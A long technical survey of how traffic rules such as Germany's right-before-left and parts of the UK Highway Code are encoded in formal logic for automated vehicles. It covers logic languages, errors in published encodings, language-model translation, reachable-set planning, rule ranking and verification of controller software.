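The braking test replaces "substantially", the vaguest word in the paragraph, with two thresholds. Suppose B is driving at 15 metres per second and is 40 metres away when A pulls out. B brakes at once and stops 16 metres short of A. This takes a deceleration of 15²/(2 × 24), or about 4.7 metres per second squared, which is more than the 4 that the same paper assumes for a driver facing a yellow light. But B never comes within 15 metres of A, so A is not at fault under the formula. If B instead slows down gently 10 metres behind A because B is about to turn, A is at fault. A better test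 would compare B's braking with what B would have done if A had stayed put, but that would have to be predicted.

Compliance with § 8 also depends on what the driver can see, but the formula covers only what happens. A driver who pulls out blindly and happens to meet nobody satisfies the formula but breaks § 8. This matters in practice for a computer, which at the moment of decision has only a forecast of where B will be a second later.

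An exception in the law is lost if the encoding has no term for it. The formula gives every approach road a value: 3 if it has no priority sign, 2 if it has a give-way sign and 1 if it has a stop sign. A forest track usually has no sign, so it gets the same value as any other unsigned road. The formula therefore requires A to wait for a tractor coming out of a track on its right, although the law requires the tractor to wait. A map-maker could correct this by giving such tracks a lower value.

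Courts can change the rule's scope without changing its text. The Local's *Driving in Germany* (2023) reports a ruling by Germany's highest civil court that right before left mostly does not apply in car parks, although many drivers believe it does. The formula applies wherever the map is labelled "intersection", so whoever labels the lanes of a car park decides whether the rule applies there, perhaps without realising that this is a legal question.

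Other parts of the regulations modify § 8. Under § 11, a driver with priority must give it up if the traffic situation requires, and another driver may rely on this only after the two have reached an understanding. The formula has no term for this understanding. It allows A to cross once B has stood still for long enough, whether or not B's driver has waved A through. If B's driver waves A through and then sets off too early, A is at fault under the formula.

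This affects the four cars that arrive together at a crossroads. Under the priorities between arcs in Qiao's model, none of them may move. Under the temporal formula, the car from the south may cross if the car from the east stays where it is, so there is at least one legal way out. But the southern car can't cross safely without knowing that the eastern car will wait, which human drivers signal by waving.

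Maierhofer and colleagues state most of their simplifications. They leave out police signals, pedestrians, cyclists, buses and railway vehicles, as well as congestion and waiting inside the junction. These omissions matter when someone reuses the formula, because the formula does not show them.

### The same rule in other languages

The choice of language determines which parts of a rule are easy to write and what a program can then do with it.

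| Language | Time | Exceptions | Typical use |
|---|---|---|---|
| Metric temporal logic | Operators with time limits | Extra conditions in the formula | Checking a recorded or planned drive |
| Answer set programming | A step number on every fact | "Unless" clauses | Finding a plan |
| Timed automata | Clocks | Extra transitions between states | Exploring everything that could happen |
| Prolog | None built in | "Unless" clauses | Answering a question about one situation |

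Researchers have also used plain linear temporal logic, for example in *Formalizing Traffic Rules for Machine Interpretability*, but this logic has no operator for "within half a second". If time runs in steps, a programmer can chain several "next" operators together, but the formula grows with each step. Maierhofer and colleagues object that answer set programming does not handle time directly either. Thielscher and Zhang address this by adding a step number to every changing fact, so the half second becomes a whole number of steps, but the programmer has to choose the length of a step.

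*Integrating Legal and Logical Specifications in Perception, Prediction, and Planning* (Manas, Keser and Knoll, 2025) mentions a project for a digital Highway Code that uses timed automata. In an automaton for the right-before-left rule, a clock could start when B leaves the shared area, and A could enter only once the clock reads at least 0.5 seconds. The one-second rule is harder to write because clocks measure time that has already passed. The designer would also have to model B's approach and verify that A is never in the area when B is less than a second away.

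Prolog is a programming language in which rules derive conclusions from facts. Sartor and Wyner, in *A Legal Logic Programming Framework for Autonomous Vehicles*, use it for rules from the UK Highway Code. They write each rule in Logical English, a restricted form of English that a program translates into Prolog, so a lawyer can read the rule that the car will use. This makes differences from the original easy to spot:

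- Rule 170 tells drivers to give way to pedestrians who are crossing, or waiting to cross, a road into or out of which the driver is turning. The encoding leaves out the turning. A car going straight on would also have to give way, even to a pedestrian on a road it will not use.
- Rule 171 tells drivers to stop at the line and wait for a safe gap. The encoding contains the duty to stop but not the gap, and nothing in it ends the duty once the car has stopped.
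- A version with exceptions exempts emergency vehicles, and also any vehicle that has a "justification". The paper's examples of justifications include time constraints, so a car in a hurry would be exempt from stopping.

Sartor and Wyner describe their handling of violations as work in progress, and a separate component determines afterwards whether a breach deserves a penalty. Even so, a rule that allows an exception for any reason constrains the vehicle very little.

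A proof assistant allows a more cautious approach. In *Formalising and Monitoring Traffic Rules for Autonomous Vehicles in Isabelle/HOL*, Rizaldi, Keinholz and colleagues (2017) first write a rule with its vague terms left abstract, then replace each term with a concrete definition in a step that the computer verifies. They use the result to generate the program that monitors the car. Lawyers can then argue about what "safe distance" means without revisiting the structure of the rule. The computer checks the logic of each step, but people still have to judge whether the concrete definition is a fair reading of the law.

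### Rules that forbid nothing

Some encoding mistakes can be found without legal expertise. A rule of the form "if p, then q" is true whenever p is false, so if p can never be true, every drive satisfies the rule. Computer scientists call such a rule vacuous.

Qiao's thesis contains one in its definition of compliance with a priority-based control. The exception for a car with priority, v′, that is about to turn off refers in print to the path of v, the car that would have to wait. Suppose v wants to move from block a to block b while v′ is in block a′, and the arc (a′, b) has priority. If v keeps to its path, the exception always applies:

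1. Car v is following its path, so the arc (a, b) is on that path.
2. A path visits each block only once, so no other arc on it ends in b.
3. Two cars cannot be in one block, so a′ differs from a, and (a′, b) is a different arc.
4. Therefore (a′, b) is not on the path of v, and v does not have to wait.

Under the rule as printed, B could drive past its give-way sign right in front of A at the small junction, because the arc (w, c) is not on B's path through s, c and n. The rule can restrict only a car that has left its path. The thesis's prose explanation suggests that the rule is meant to use the path of v′, and changing this one symbol fixes the definition.

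Thielscher and Zhang's program has a similar gap. Its yield rule makes a car wait if another car is "at" an arc with higher priority. In that rule, "at" takes three entries (the car, its block and the block it is going to), but everywhere else in the program it takes only the first two. No rule produces the three-entry version, so no car has to wait for a car that is standing at the line. The separate ban on moving at the same time as a car with priority still works. At the small junction, B would therefore be free to go whenever A hesitated.

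Just deleting the third entry would make cars wait for any car in the block with priority, even one about to turn off. A full repair needs a new fact that records each car's planned next arc. The program could derive this from the cars' submitted plans.

Two routine tests would have caught both slips. A program can list every fact that some rule needs but no rule or input supplies, and that list would include the three-entry "at". It can also search a small junction for a flow that only the rule in question forbids. If there is none, the rule probably contains a mistake. A third test, searching for a flow in which every car gets through, exposes rules that forbid too much.

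### Rules that contradict their examples

A consistency check tests whether a set of rules and facts can all be true together. Thielscher and Zhang's worked example fails it because all four cars use arcs that the printed traffic-light schedule has closed. In the schedule, the arcs from b5 to b6 and from b20 to b15 start closed. The road authority closes the arc from b10 to b9 at step 1 and the one from b14 to b15 at step 2, then at steps 3 and 4 opens the two that started closed. Each change takes effect one step later.

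| Move in the printed plans | Step | Under the printed schedule | With the two pairs of arcs exchanged |
|---|---|---|---|
| v1 from b5 to b6 | 0 | Closed | Open |
| v2 from b5 to b6 | 1 | Closed | Open |
| v3 from b10 to b9 | 5 | Closed | Open |
| v4 from b14 to b15 | 4 | Closed | Closed until step 5 |

The two pairs of arcs probably changed places in print. The emergency plan in the same paper supports this, because in it the authority opens the arcs from b10 to b9 and from b14 to b15, and the rules allow it to open only closed arcs. If the pairs are swapped back, v4 still moves one step early, but its move would also fit if the authority opened the arc from b14 to b15 before the one from b10 to b9.

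The printed input for the solver contains another slip, giving v3's waiting steps as "noop". Under the rules, only the road authority can make that move, and cars wait by choosing "stay". The program rejects illegal moves, so it has no solution as printed, and Thielscher and Zhang must have run a different version.

Qiao's thesis has a smaller inconsistency of the same kind. In its T-junction example, the text says that a stop sign makes cars on arc e14 wait for cars on e8, but the printed list of priorities includes no arc that cars on e14 must wait for.

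None of these slips affects the ideas behind the two models, and each takes a line or less to correct. Supervisors, examiners or editors presumably saw these pages, so careful reading offers little protection against such errors. A solver would have rejected the schedule and the plans the first time it ran the printed text. Thielscher and Zhang point out that theorem provers built for game rules can check traffic rules for desired properties.

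### Comparing two versions of a rule

Two encodings are equivalent if they permit exactly the same flows. A program tests this by searching for a flow that one permits and the other forbids. At the small junction, the printed version of Qiao's definition permits B to enter c while A waits in w, but the repaired version forbids it, so this single step shows that the two versions are not equivalent.

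Comparing Thielscher and Zhang's program with Qiao's definition of a flow would likewise show the missing ban on cars swapping places. Two blocks, b and b′, with open arcs in both directions and a car in each, are enough to reveal the problem. A fourth constraint on joint moves would fix it by forbidding one car to go from b to b′ in the same step as another goes from b′ to b.

Such a search can find most slips with only a few blocks and steps, so it takes little computation, although the amount grows quickly with the size of the junction. Finding no difference within those limits does not prove the two versions equivalent in general. If two people misread the law in the same way, their encodings will agree and the search will miss the error. The test is therefore most useful when different people write the two versions without consulting each other, preferably in different languages.

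### Comparison with recorded driving

Recorded traffic provides an independent check on the formulas. If nearly every driver at a quiet junction breaks an encoded rule, the encoding is probably wrong. Maierhofer and colleagues ran their formulas on more than 2,000 recorded and simulated road users. Drones had recorded the real traffic at two German junctions with signs. Almost all drivers there obeyed the formulas for priority signs and for giving way to oncoming traffic when turning left.

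Only about 90 per cent of the vehicles satisfied the formula for stop signs. That is low, according to the paper, given that most of them never passed a stop sign and so satisfied the formula vacuously. If those vehicles made up 80 per cent of the total, for example, half of the drivers who did pass a stop sign broke the rule. A compliance figure should count only the drivers to whom the rule applied.

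The figure also reflects both bad driving and the strictness of the formula. The formula requires a car to stand still for three seconds within a metre of the line, and many drivers rolled through slowly or stopped on the line or just past it. A driver who stopped properly for two seconds would fail too. Recordings can show that driving departs from the formula, but deciding whether the driver or the formula is wrong requires a legal judgement.

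Both junctions have signs, and the paper reports no result from them for right before left. Maierhofer and colleagues tested that formula on scenarios they made by hand, which can include rare situations but reflect their own reading of the rule. They also tested the traffic-light formula in the simulator SUMO, where about 18 per cent of the vehicles violated it, mostly by stopping slightly too late. The simulated drivers behaved partly at random, so this result is weak evidence about real drivers.

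### Translation by language models

Translating a whole traffic code by hand takes experts a long time, so researchers have tried using large language models. *TR2MTL* (2024) presents a system that translates traffic rules into metric temporal logic, along with 50 pairs of rules and formulas for testing it. The rules come from the United Nations convention and the German regulations, and some have exceptions, such as right of way for emergency vehicles. A person reviews the system's output.

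Zin, Fungwacharakorn and colleagues (2026), in *Structured Four-Stage Legal Translation*, tried to do without the human reviewer. They took twenty rules that German courts had derived from a single road marking, the solid white line, and had the model GPT-4.1 translate each into Prolog. Their prompt leads the model through four stages:

1. It identifies who may or must do what, under which conditions and with which exceptions, and lists facts that the rule takes for granted.
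2. It describes the traffic scene in ordinary language.
3. It turns the description into logic, where possible with terms from a list of 60.
4. It writes out the Prolog code with a short explanation.

For example, one rule prohibits a driver on a road with a solid white line from using the oncoming lane to overtake. The rule's text does not include the facts that such a road has at least two lanes and that the line separates traffic in opposite directions, so the model has to supply both before the code can work.

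People then judged whether each translation ran and was faithful to the rule.

| Method | Correct, out of 20 |
|---|---|
| Four stages, without examples | 15 |
| Direct translation from ordinary English, with 19 examples | 12 |
| Translation from simplified English, with 19 examples | 11 |

The four-stage prompt corrected four rules that direct translation got wrong, but got one wrong that direct translation had right. If the two methods were equally good, a split at least this uneven would happen by chance three times in eight, so the four-stage prompt's advantage is uncertain. GPT-4.1 dates from 2025, and newer models may well score higher. The test contains no rule about right of way at junctions.

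One translation required a lane to be for both traffic going straight on and traffic turning left, where the rule had "or". One rule forbids overtaking because the lane is too narrow, and no method captured that reason. The model tended to translate "stop until the light turns green" as a permanent ban, since Prolog has no built-in representation of time. When rules conflicted, the model did not consistently record which one took priority.

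The language model mostly kept vague terms as named conditions without defining them. For example, it would write "safe_distance" without a number, which is faithful to the law but gives a car no threshold to check. Maierhofer and colleagues had to choose such numbers themselves. If a language model filled them in without saying so, it would be making the same choice, but nobody would be responsible for it.

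Even 75 per cent is far too low for unsupervised use. If errors were independent, ten rules translated with that accuracy would all be correct only about 6 per cent of the time. But a wrong translation does no harm if a check catches it. A test for a flow in which a car moves off on green would reject the permanent ban. The mistaken "and" is harder to catch, because the rule still forbids something and lets traffic through. An independent second translation might expose it. Zin and colleagues would use the model to generate possible readings of a rule for experts to validate.

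### Regulations as official data

If each company translates the law for itself, each will make its own mistakes. An official machine-readable version would at least give companies a shared translation to check. According to a survey by Manas and colleagues, the US Federal Highway Administration began developing a prototype database of traffic regulations for automated vehicles in 2021. The survey also describes a method by McLachlan and others that turns legal text into structured English, then Boolean logic, and finally diagrams called "Lawmaps", which lawyers and engineers can both read. Encoding a whole traffic code is so laborious that most researchers start with part of it, such as the rules for motorways.

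A car needs local facts as well as general rules. Right before left is the same formula throughout Germany, but whether it applies at a particular junction depends on the signs there. In Thielscher and Zhang's scheme, cars receive the rules and the local facts from the roadside and need not read signs with their cameras, so the facts matter as much as the formula. An official database would also need to record when each entry took effect, because a court ruling like the one on car parks can suddenly make an encoding out of date.

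Missing data can be more dangerous than an obviously wrong entry. Suppose the southern approach of the small junction has a give-way sign that is missing from B's map. Maierhofer and colleagues treat a road without a recorded priority sign as an ordinary unsigned road, so both approaches get the value 3 and the formula defaults to right before left. B is on A's right, so B's software calculates that A must wait, but A is on the priority road and drives on. A database can prevent this by recording "no sign here" explicitly, so that software can distinguish an unsigned road from an unsurveyed one.

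## Holding one vehicle to the rules among human drivers

Even with a complete map and a correct formula, a car controls only its own movements. Because any human driver can run a red light, nobody can prove that a whole junction will stay free of collisions. One can still prove that a single vehicle, which researchers call the ego vehicle, does not break the rule if the others behave as assumed. In *SANDRA*, Lin, Illing and Althoff (2025) call a vehicle legally safe if it cannot cause any violation of the traffic rules.

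Such a proof is only as reliable as its assumptions about other drivers. Suppose car A is driving towards a junction at 15 metres per second. A program that assumes A will hold its speed predicts that it will be 30 metres further on after 2 seconds. If the program instead allows for any braking or acceleration up to 5 metres per second squared, A could be anywhere from 20 to 40 metres further on after 2 seconds, and anywhere from 22.5 to 67.5 after 3 seconds. Researchers call the single forecast a most likely trajectory and the range a set-based prediction. The range gives a much stronger guarantee, but it grows with the square of the time, so beyond a few seconds it can fill the road and leave the ego vehicle with no feasible plan.

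### Rule-compliant reachable sets

An ordinary planner generates many candidate trajectories and then tests them against the rules. Irani Liu and Althoff (2023), in *Specification-Compliant Driving Corridors for Motion Planning of Automated Vehicles*, reverse the order. Like the auction of Mascetta and colleagues, their program starts from the vehicle's reachable set. It then discards whatever breaks a rule and plans inside the rest:

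1. The program computes the reachable set for each step of the planning period, which in the tests had 15 steps of 0.2 seconds. It leaves out states in which the vehicle would be off the road or hit another vehicle at its predicted position.
2. It splits the set at each step into pieces and labels each piece with predicates, which are basic statements such as "in lane 2", "behind the stop line" or "has priority over car A". Every predicate is either true throughout a piece or false throughout it.
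3. It merges neighbouring pieces that have the same labels and links two pieces if the vehicle can get from one to the other in one step. A path through the resulting graph is a driving corridor, which limits the vehicle's position and speed at each step.
4. It translates the traffic rules into automata that accept only sequences of labels that obey them. Combining the automata with the graph leaves only the corridors that comply.
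5. It scores these corridors, for example by progress and by room to manoeuvre, and gives the best one to an ordinary trajectory planner.

The number of corridors grows exponentially with the number of steps, but the program doesn't have to list them, and the time for the check grows only linearly with the number of pieces. In a scenario with three lanes and six other cars, an older method that examined paths one at a time would have had to check about 250 billion paths.

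One reachable set can combine time-based and priority-based conditions, because both limit where the vehicle may be at each step. At the small junction with the blocks w, s, c, e and n, suppose car B is in s at time 1 and has a give-way sign. B's software predicts that A will move from w to c at time 2 and to e at time 3. It also predicts that another car, C, will enter w at time 2, hesitate there for one step, then move to c at time 4 and to e at time 5. To make its slot at the next junction, B must be in n at time 6. The table shows the blocks B could be in as the software adds each condition.

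| Time | B hits nobody | B also gives way | B is also in n at time 6 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | s | s | s |
| 2 | s | s | s |
| 3 | s, c | s | s |
| 4 | s, n | s | s |
| 5 | s, c, n | s, c | c |
| 6 | s, c, n | s, c, n | n |

Without the sign, B could pass through c at time 3 while C hesitates. The sign forbids this because C is waiting in w. Adding the slot leaves only one plan, in which B stays in s until time 4, enters c at time 5 and reaches n at time 6. If the slot were for time 5, no plan would be left, and the software could report the conflict before searching for a trajectory.

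Irani Liu and Althoff tested a similar combination on a motorway. The ego vehicle was in the left lane while another car was joining from a slip road, a situation in which a German rule forbids the ego vehicle to move into the right lane. An ordinary planner produced 3,839 drivable trajectories, of which 58 per cent obeyed the rule. When the vehicle also had to reach a certain stretch of road between 1 and 2.4 seconds after the start, only 18 of the 3,839 complied. Planning strictly inside the corridor produced 62 trajectories, all of which complied. The ordinary planner found its first compliant trajectory faster in the easier cases, but adding the time window made its search take almost a hundred times longer.

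In a benchmark of more than 50 randomly chosen scenarios, three quarters of the reachable-set computations took less than 250 milliseconds on a laptop for a planning period of 3 seconds. The benchmark's predicates did not include right of way, so junction rules may take longer. The computation is faster in dangerous situations because the vehicle has fewer options left. In one crowded scene, the average time fell from 140 milliseconds to 4 as the researchers raised the vehicle's initial speed until a collision was unavoidable.

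The program treats the vehicle as a point that can accelerate forwards and sideways independently, so the computed set is a little too large, as it is in other reachability analyses. If the set is empty, there is therefore no compliant plan, given the predictions. There may also be no compliant plan when the set is not empty, so another program has to check that the final trajectory is drivable and free of collisions.

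If the planner finds no new plan, the car follows a fail-safe trajectory, which ends in a state that stays safe indefinitely, such as standing still. The car computes this trajectory in advance, much as Ahn and Del Vecchio's supervisor stores a safe set of controls at each step. A car that adopts a new plan only when it has a fail-safe trajectory for that plan will always have one available, as long as the other vehicles stay within their predicted ranges.

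### Filtering a language model's proposals

SANDRA uses the same analysis to check decisions made by a large language model. Language models can account for unusual circumstances or a passenger's wishes, but they sometimes invent facts and reason poorly about how a car moves. In SANDRA, the model receives a written description of the scene and ranks pairs of actions. Each pair combines a speed action (keep, accelerate, decelerate or stop) with a lane action (stay, move left or move right).

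The program translates each pair into temporal logic. "Accelerate and stay in lane", for example, becomes

G (a > 0.2) ∧ G (in current lane),

where a is the acceleration in metres per second squared. It then adds the traffic rules and computes the reachable set. The car takes the highest-ranked pair whose set stays non-empty throughout the planning period. If every pair fails, the car uses its fail-safe trajectory.

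In one case, a car travelling at 7.7 metres per second was approaching a German junction with traffic lights when its passenger instructed it to "drive faster". The model GPT-4o first proposed accelerating into the right lane. The reachable set for this was empty after 2.4 seconds because the car ahead was in the way. Its next proposal, to change lanes at a steady speed, also failed. Its last, to slow down and stay in lane, passed even with set-based predictions of the other cars but failed once the program added the traffic rules. The car was already so close to the one ahead that it could restore a safe distance only by braking hard, and another rule forbids braking hard without good reason. The car therefore had to make a fail-safe stop.

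Lin and colleagues also ran SANDRA on a simulated motorway and compared it with DiLu, an earlier driving agent that uses a language model without formal verification. The table gives the results for dense traffic on four lanes, from 30 runs of 30 steps for each version.

| Version | Runs without a collision | Average steps without a collision or rule violation | Fail-safe steps |
|---|---|---|---|
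| DiLu | 53% | 8.0 | none available |
| SANDRA, most likely trajectories, no rules in the filter | 73% | 10.9 | 7% |
| SANDRA, most likely trajectories, with rules | 97% | 19.9 | 25% |
| SANDRA, set-based predictions, no rules in the filter | 100% | 14.1 | 7% |
| SANDRA, set-based predictions, with rules | 100% | 20.9 | 27% |

The versions with set-based predictions had no collisions in the two other traffic settings either. But a filter with weak predictions can be worse than no filter. In lighter traffic, the version that used most likely trajectories and no rules avoided collisions in 25 of 30 runs, compared with 28 for DiLu alone. Even the best version broke at least one of three rules in about 30 per cent of its steps, partly because the simulator often started the car too close to the one ahead. All the simulated drivers followed a standard model of driving behaviour, so the runs were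 only a mild test of assumptions about people.

Writing the traffic rules into the prompt barely changed how often the model's proposals were safe, so the rules have to be in the filter. The filter takes 0.033 seconds on average. GPT-4o, a model from 2024, took 5.56 seconds, during which a car at 10 metres per second travels 56 metres. A small Qwen3 model running locally took 0.67 seconds. Checking all twelve pairs of actions was faster than waiting for a language model to answer. The language model is therefore useful only for choosing among safe actions, where a passenger's preferences may matter.

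### From one careful vehicle to safe traffic

If every vehicle kept to the rules on its own, would traffic as a whole be safe without a manager? Bozga and Sifakis (2024), in *Compositionally Safe Construction of Autonomous Driving Systems*, prove that it would, under certain assumptions. Their argument runs as follows:

1. Every driving situation is one of three kinds: following a road, merging into a road with priority, or crossing a junction.
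2. At each moment, a vehicle has a free space, which is the part of its route that it has the right to use. The free space extends at most to the vehicle or sign ahead, and it is shorter if speed limits require it.
3. Each vehicle drives slowly enough to stop within its free space. If x is its position, B(v) its braking distance from speed v and π the end of its free space, then x + B(v) ≤ π.
4. A vehicle extends its free space across a merge or junction only when the traffic rules allow it and a clearance condition holds. As a result, no two free spaces overlap.
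5. In each time step, every vehicle stays inside its own free space and nobody else moves into it.
6. Safety is therefore an invariant, and traffic that starts in a safe state stays in one.

The clearance condition depends on the type of control. At a traffic light, a car may go only if the light is green, the junction is clear, and the car would reach the line before a yellow phase starting now had ended. It must also be able to leave the junction before any cross traffic gets a green light. At a give-way sign, the condition is

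V · t + B(V) ≤ d,

where V is the speed limit on the main road, d is the distance of the nearest approaching car from the junction, and t is the time the waiting car needs to get across. Suppose V is 15 metres per second and t is 5 seconds, and that cars brake at 3.4 metres per second squared. The approaching car could cover 75 metres in the meantime and would need another 33 to stop, so it must be at least 108 metres away. The six-second gap for driving straight across, by comparison, corresponds to 90 metres.

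The proof assumes that there is always a car just beyond what the vehicle can see. For a vehicle on a side road, this imaginary car is approaching along the main road at the speed limit. If a hedge limits the view along the main road to 60 metres, the imaginary car is always 60 metres away. The condition requires 108 metres, so a car that has stopped at the sign never sets off, even if the main road is empty. This is safe but makes the junction unusable. German law lets drivers edge forward when the view is blocked, but Bozga and Sifakis's policy has no such manoeuvre.

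The proof also assumes that the limit of visibility never moves back towards the vehicle. A car travelling at 15 metres per second needs 33 metres to stop, so it can stop in time with a clear view of 50 metres. If fog then cuts the view to 20 metres, the car is no longer safe by the proof's definition.

The weakest assumption is that all drivers follow the rules. The give-way condition leaves some margin for speeding, because it reserves 33 metres for braking. In the example, a driver on the main road travelling at 20 metres per second would still be 8 metres from the junction when the crossing car cleared it. At 25 metres per second, the driver would hit the crossing car unless one of them reacted. The proof doesn't cover drivers who run red lights, and its rule for changing lanes relies on other drivers using their indicators.

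Braking ability is also easy to get wrong, because the formula depends on the approaching car's brakes and tyres, which the waiting vehicle can't inspect. On ice, where a car might brake at only 1 metre per second squared, it would need about 112 metres to stop from 15 metres per second, instead of 33. If a designer used the icy figure everywhere, cars would wait for gaps that rarely come.

Another assumption is that ordinary road separates each junction or merge from the next, which is not the case in many town centres. The car's computer must also update often enough that the car never travels further than its braking distance between updates. If the lowest speed limit is 5 kilometres an hour, the computer must update at least every 200 milliseconds.

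Part of the proof still holds for a single automated car among human drivers. As long as nobody speeds or cuts into its free space, a car that can stop within that space will remain able to do so. If there is a collision, somebody else must have broken a rule, or an assumption about roads, visibility or brakes must have failed. This helps settle who was responsible but does not protect the passengers. Bozga and Sifakis had not yet tried the method in simulation.

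### Human drivers at a managed junction

A junction controller can coordinate automated cars with human drivers if it requires very little of the humans. Qian and colleagues extended their priority system to do this. Automated cars receive their place in the priority order by radio, while roadside sensors detect human-driven cars and request places for them. The human drivers see only a traffic light, which the automated cars ignore.

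The system assumes that human drivers obey the light, do not overtake near the junction and keep a safe distance from the car ahead. A safe distance is the distance travelled during the driver's reaction time plus any difference in braking distance. With a reaction time of one second, a driver following an identical car at 10 metres per second needs 10 metres.

The controller can't expect a human driver to wait inside the junction for a particular car from another road. It therefore gives a human driver a green light in only two cases:

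- Every car that has priority over the human driver has already left the shared part of the road, or is ahead on the same path.
- The human driver is in a virtual platoon, which is a group of cars on one path with an automated car at the front and consecutive places in the order.

At the small junction, suppose A and B are automated and a human-driven car, D, is behind B in the southern lane. The controller sets the order A, B, D. B waits for A, and D has to wait too because it can't overtake B, so D's driver follows the order without being told it. B and D must be consecutive in the order. If another car were ranked between them, the order would require D to stop for it, but D would follow B across. If B were not there, the controller would keep D's light red until A had left c.

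Qian and colleagues prove that no collisions occur under these assumptions. But a driver who fails to notice the green light can hold up every car that has to go after theirs. The controller also has to predict where human drivers are going, so Qian and colleagues assume separate lanes for turning left, turning right and driving straight on.

### When the rules cannot all be kept

Sometimes no plan obeys every rule. Suppose a car has stalled in a lane next to a solid white line. A car behind it can stay in the lane and wait for a tow truck, or cross the line to pass. A planner that treats every rule as absolute will wait for as long as the tow truck takes.

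Developers often handle such conflicts by giving each violation a penalty and minimising the total. Halder, Kiltz and colleagues (2026) argue in *Lexicographic Minimum-Violation Motion Planning using Signal Temporal Logic* that suitable penalties vary greatly between situations and are hard to tune. If the penalties are badly chosen, a long enough delay could be penalised more than a collision.

A rulebook ranks the rules instead. It can place one rule above another, give two rules the same rank or leave them unranked. Leaving two rules unranked accurately reflects that nobody has decided which matters more, but it can leave the car unable to choose a plan. For example, if one plan breaks the speed limit and another crosses a solid line, a rulebook that doesn't rank these two rules gives the car no basis for choosing between the plans.

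Irani Liu and Althoff's program can use ranked groups of rules. It applies the most important group first, then adds the others in order, stopping before any group that would leave no corridor. For the stalled car, it might apply the rules on collisions and progress but drop the solid-line rule. Nothing in the rules would then limit how long the car stays on the wrong side, because the program only distinguishes between keeping a rule and breaking it.

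Halder and colleagues rank all the rules in a single list and measure how badly a plan breaks each one, including how far it strays and for how long. Their planner compares plans lexicographically, choosing the one with the smaller violation of the highest-ranked rule on which they differ.

Comparing plans rule by rule is usually slow, so Halder and colleagues turn the list of violations into one number. They round each violation to one of a fixed number of levels and write the levels one after another in binary, with the most important rule first. The smallest number then belongs to the best plan. With eight levels for each rule, from 0 to 7, the combined number for four rules is

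512 · (rule 1) + 64 · (rule 2) + 8 · (rule 3) + (rule 4).

For the stalled car, the violations might be as follows.

| Plan | 1. Avoid collisions | 2. Return to own lane | 3. Make progress | 4. Stay off the solid line | Combined number |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pass and return | 0 | 0 | 0 | 4 | 4 |
| Wait behind | 0 | 0 | 5 | 0 | 40 |
| Pass and stay out | 0 | 1 | 0 | 6 | 70 |
| Squeeze past and scrape the car | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 512 |

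The car passes and returns to its lane. Violations of rules 2 to 4 together add at most 511, so they cannot outweigh a collision. In a similar example by Halder and colleagues, the trajectory that makes the most progress loses because it never returns to its lane.

Rounding also changes how small differences in progress count. In a strict ranking without rounding, a plan that crosses the solid line would beat one that stays off it by making just one centimetre more progress. With rounding, if both plans fall into the same level for progress, the plan that stays off the line wins. The designer therefore has to choose the levels as carefully as the ranking.

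Swapping rules 3 and 4 would make the car wait, since waiting would then score 5 and passing 32. Someone has to decide which order is right, and the answer may depend on the country and on how long the tow truck will take to arrive. Ranking the rules also doesn't make a manoeuvre legal. Unless the law has an exception for obstacles, the car that passes still breaks a rule, though in the least harmful way available.

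### From a verified plan to running software

A plan that obeys every rule only helps if the car follows it. In driving software, a controller turns the planned trajectory into steering and acceleration, and its code is usually too complex to verify directly. *Verifying Autoware Controller Node by Combining Model Verification and Runtime Monitoring* tests how far a proof about a simple model applies to such code.

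The model covers the approach to one waypoint, a point on the planned trajectory with a target speed. Proofs in the theorem prover KeYmaera X show that the vehicle stays within a narrow band around the arc to the waypoint, that its speed is in the target range whenever it arrives, and that it can always reach the waypoint. The proofs hold for any steering and acceleration that satisfy certain conditions.

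To measure how often Autoware's commands satisfy these conditions, the researcher ran 163 driving tasks on a map of Tokyo's Shinjuku district, in a simple simulator and a more detailed one with a physics engine. A program split the recorded drives into thousands of short stretches, each ending at a waypoint. The table shows the results for tolerances of 0.2 metres in position and 0.8 metres per second in speed.

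| Stretch of driving | Simple simulator | Detailed simulator |
|---|---|---|
| Met all conditions and reached the waypoint | 83.9% | 77.3% |
| Met all conditions but missed the waypoint | 0% | 0% |
| Broke a condition but reached the waypoint | 1.1% | 1.2% |
| Broke a condition and missed the waypoint | 5.7% | 10.3% |
| Did not meet the conditions at the start | 9.4% | 11.2% |

Whenever the software met the conditions, the car arrived within the tolerance, as expected from the proof. But the proof did not cover about a sixth of the stretches in the simple simulator and almost a quarter in the detailed one. With a tolerance of 5 centimetres, those shares rose to 36 and 56 per cent.

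These figures exclude seven tasks in the simple simulator and 19 in the detailed one, which produced no record because planning or control failed. The cause of the failures in the detailed simulator is unclear. An earlier version of the paper counted 41 tasks in the detailed simulator as failures, presumably because of a fault in how the experiments were run, and the researcher had to repeat them.

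The study covers one of Autoware's two steering methods and does not verify that the car avoids collisions. The program checked the conditions only after each drive, but it is fast enough to run during a drive and could signal the car to switch to a fail-safe trajectory.

Planners can already use the measured accuracy to set a safety margin. The position tolerances that best fitted Autoware's behaviour were 20 to 40 centimetres. If a verified plan has the car stop 10 centimetres before a give-way line, an error of that size can carry its front bumper over the line. The planner should therefore place the line at least 40 centimetres closer to the car than it really is, and closer still on a real road, where the car's estimate of its own position is also subject to error.
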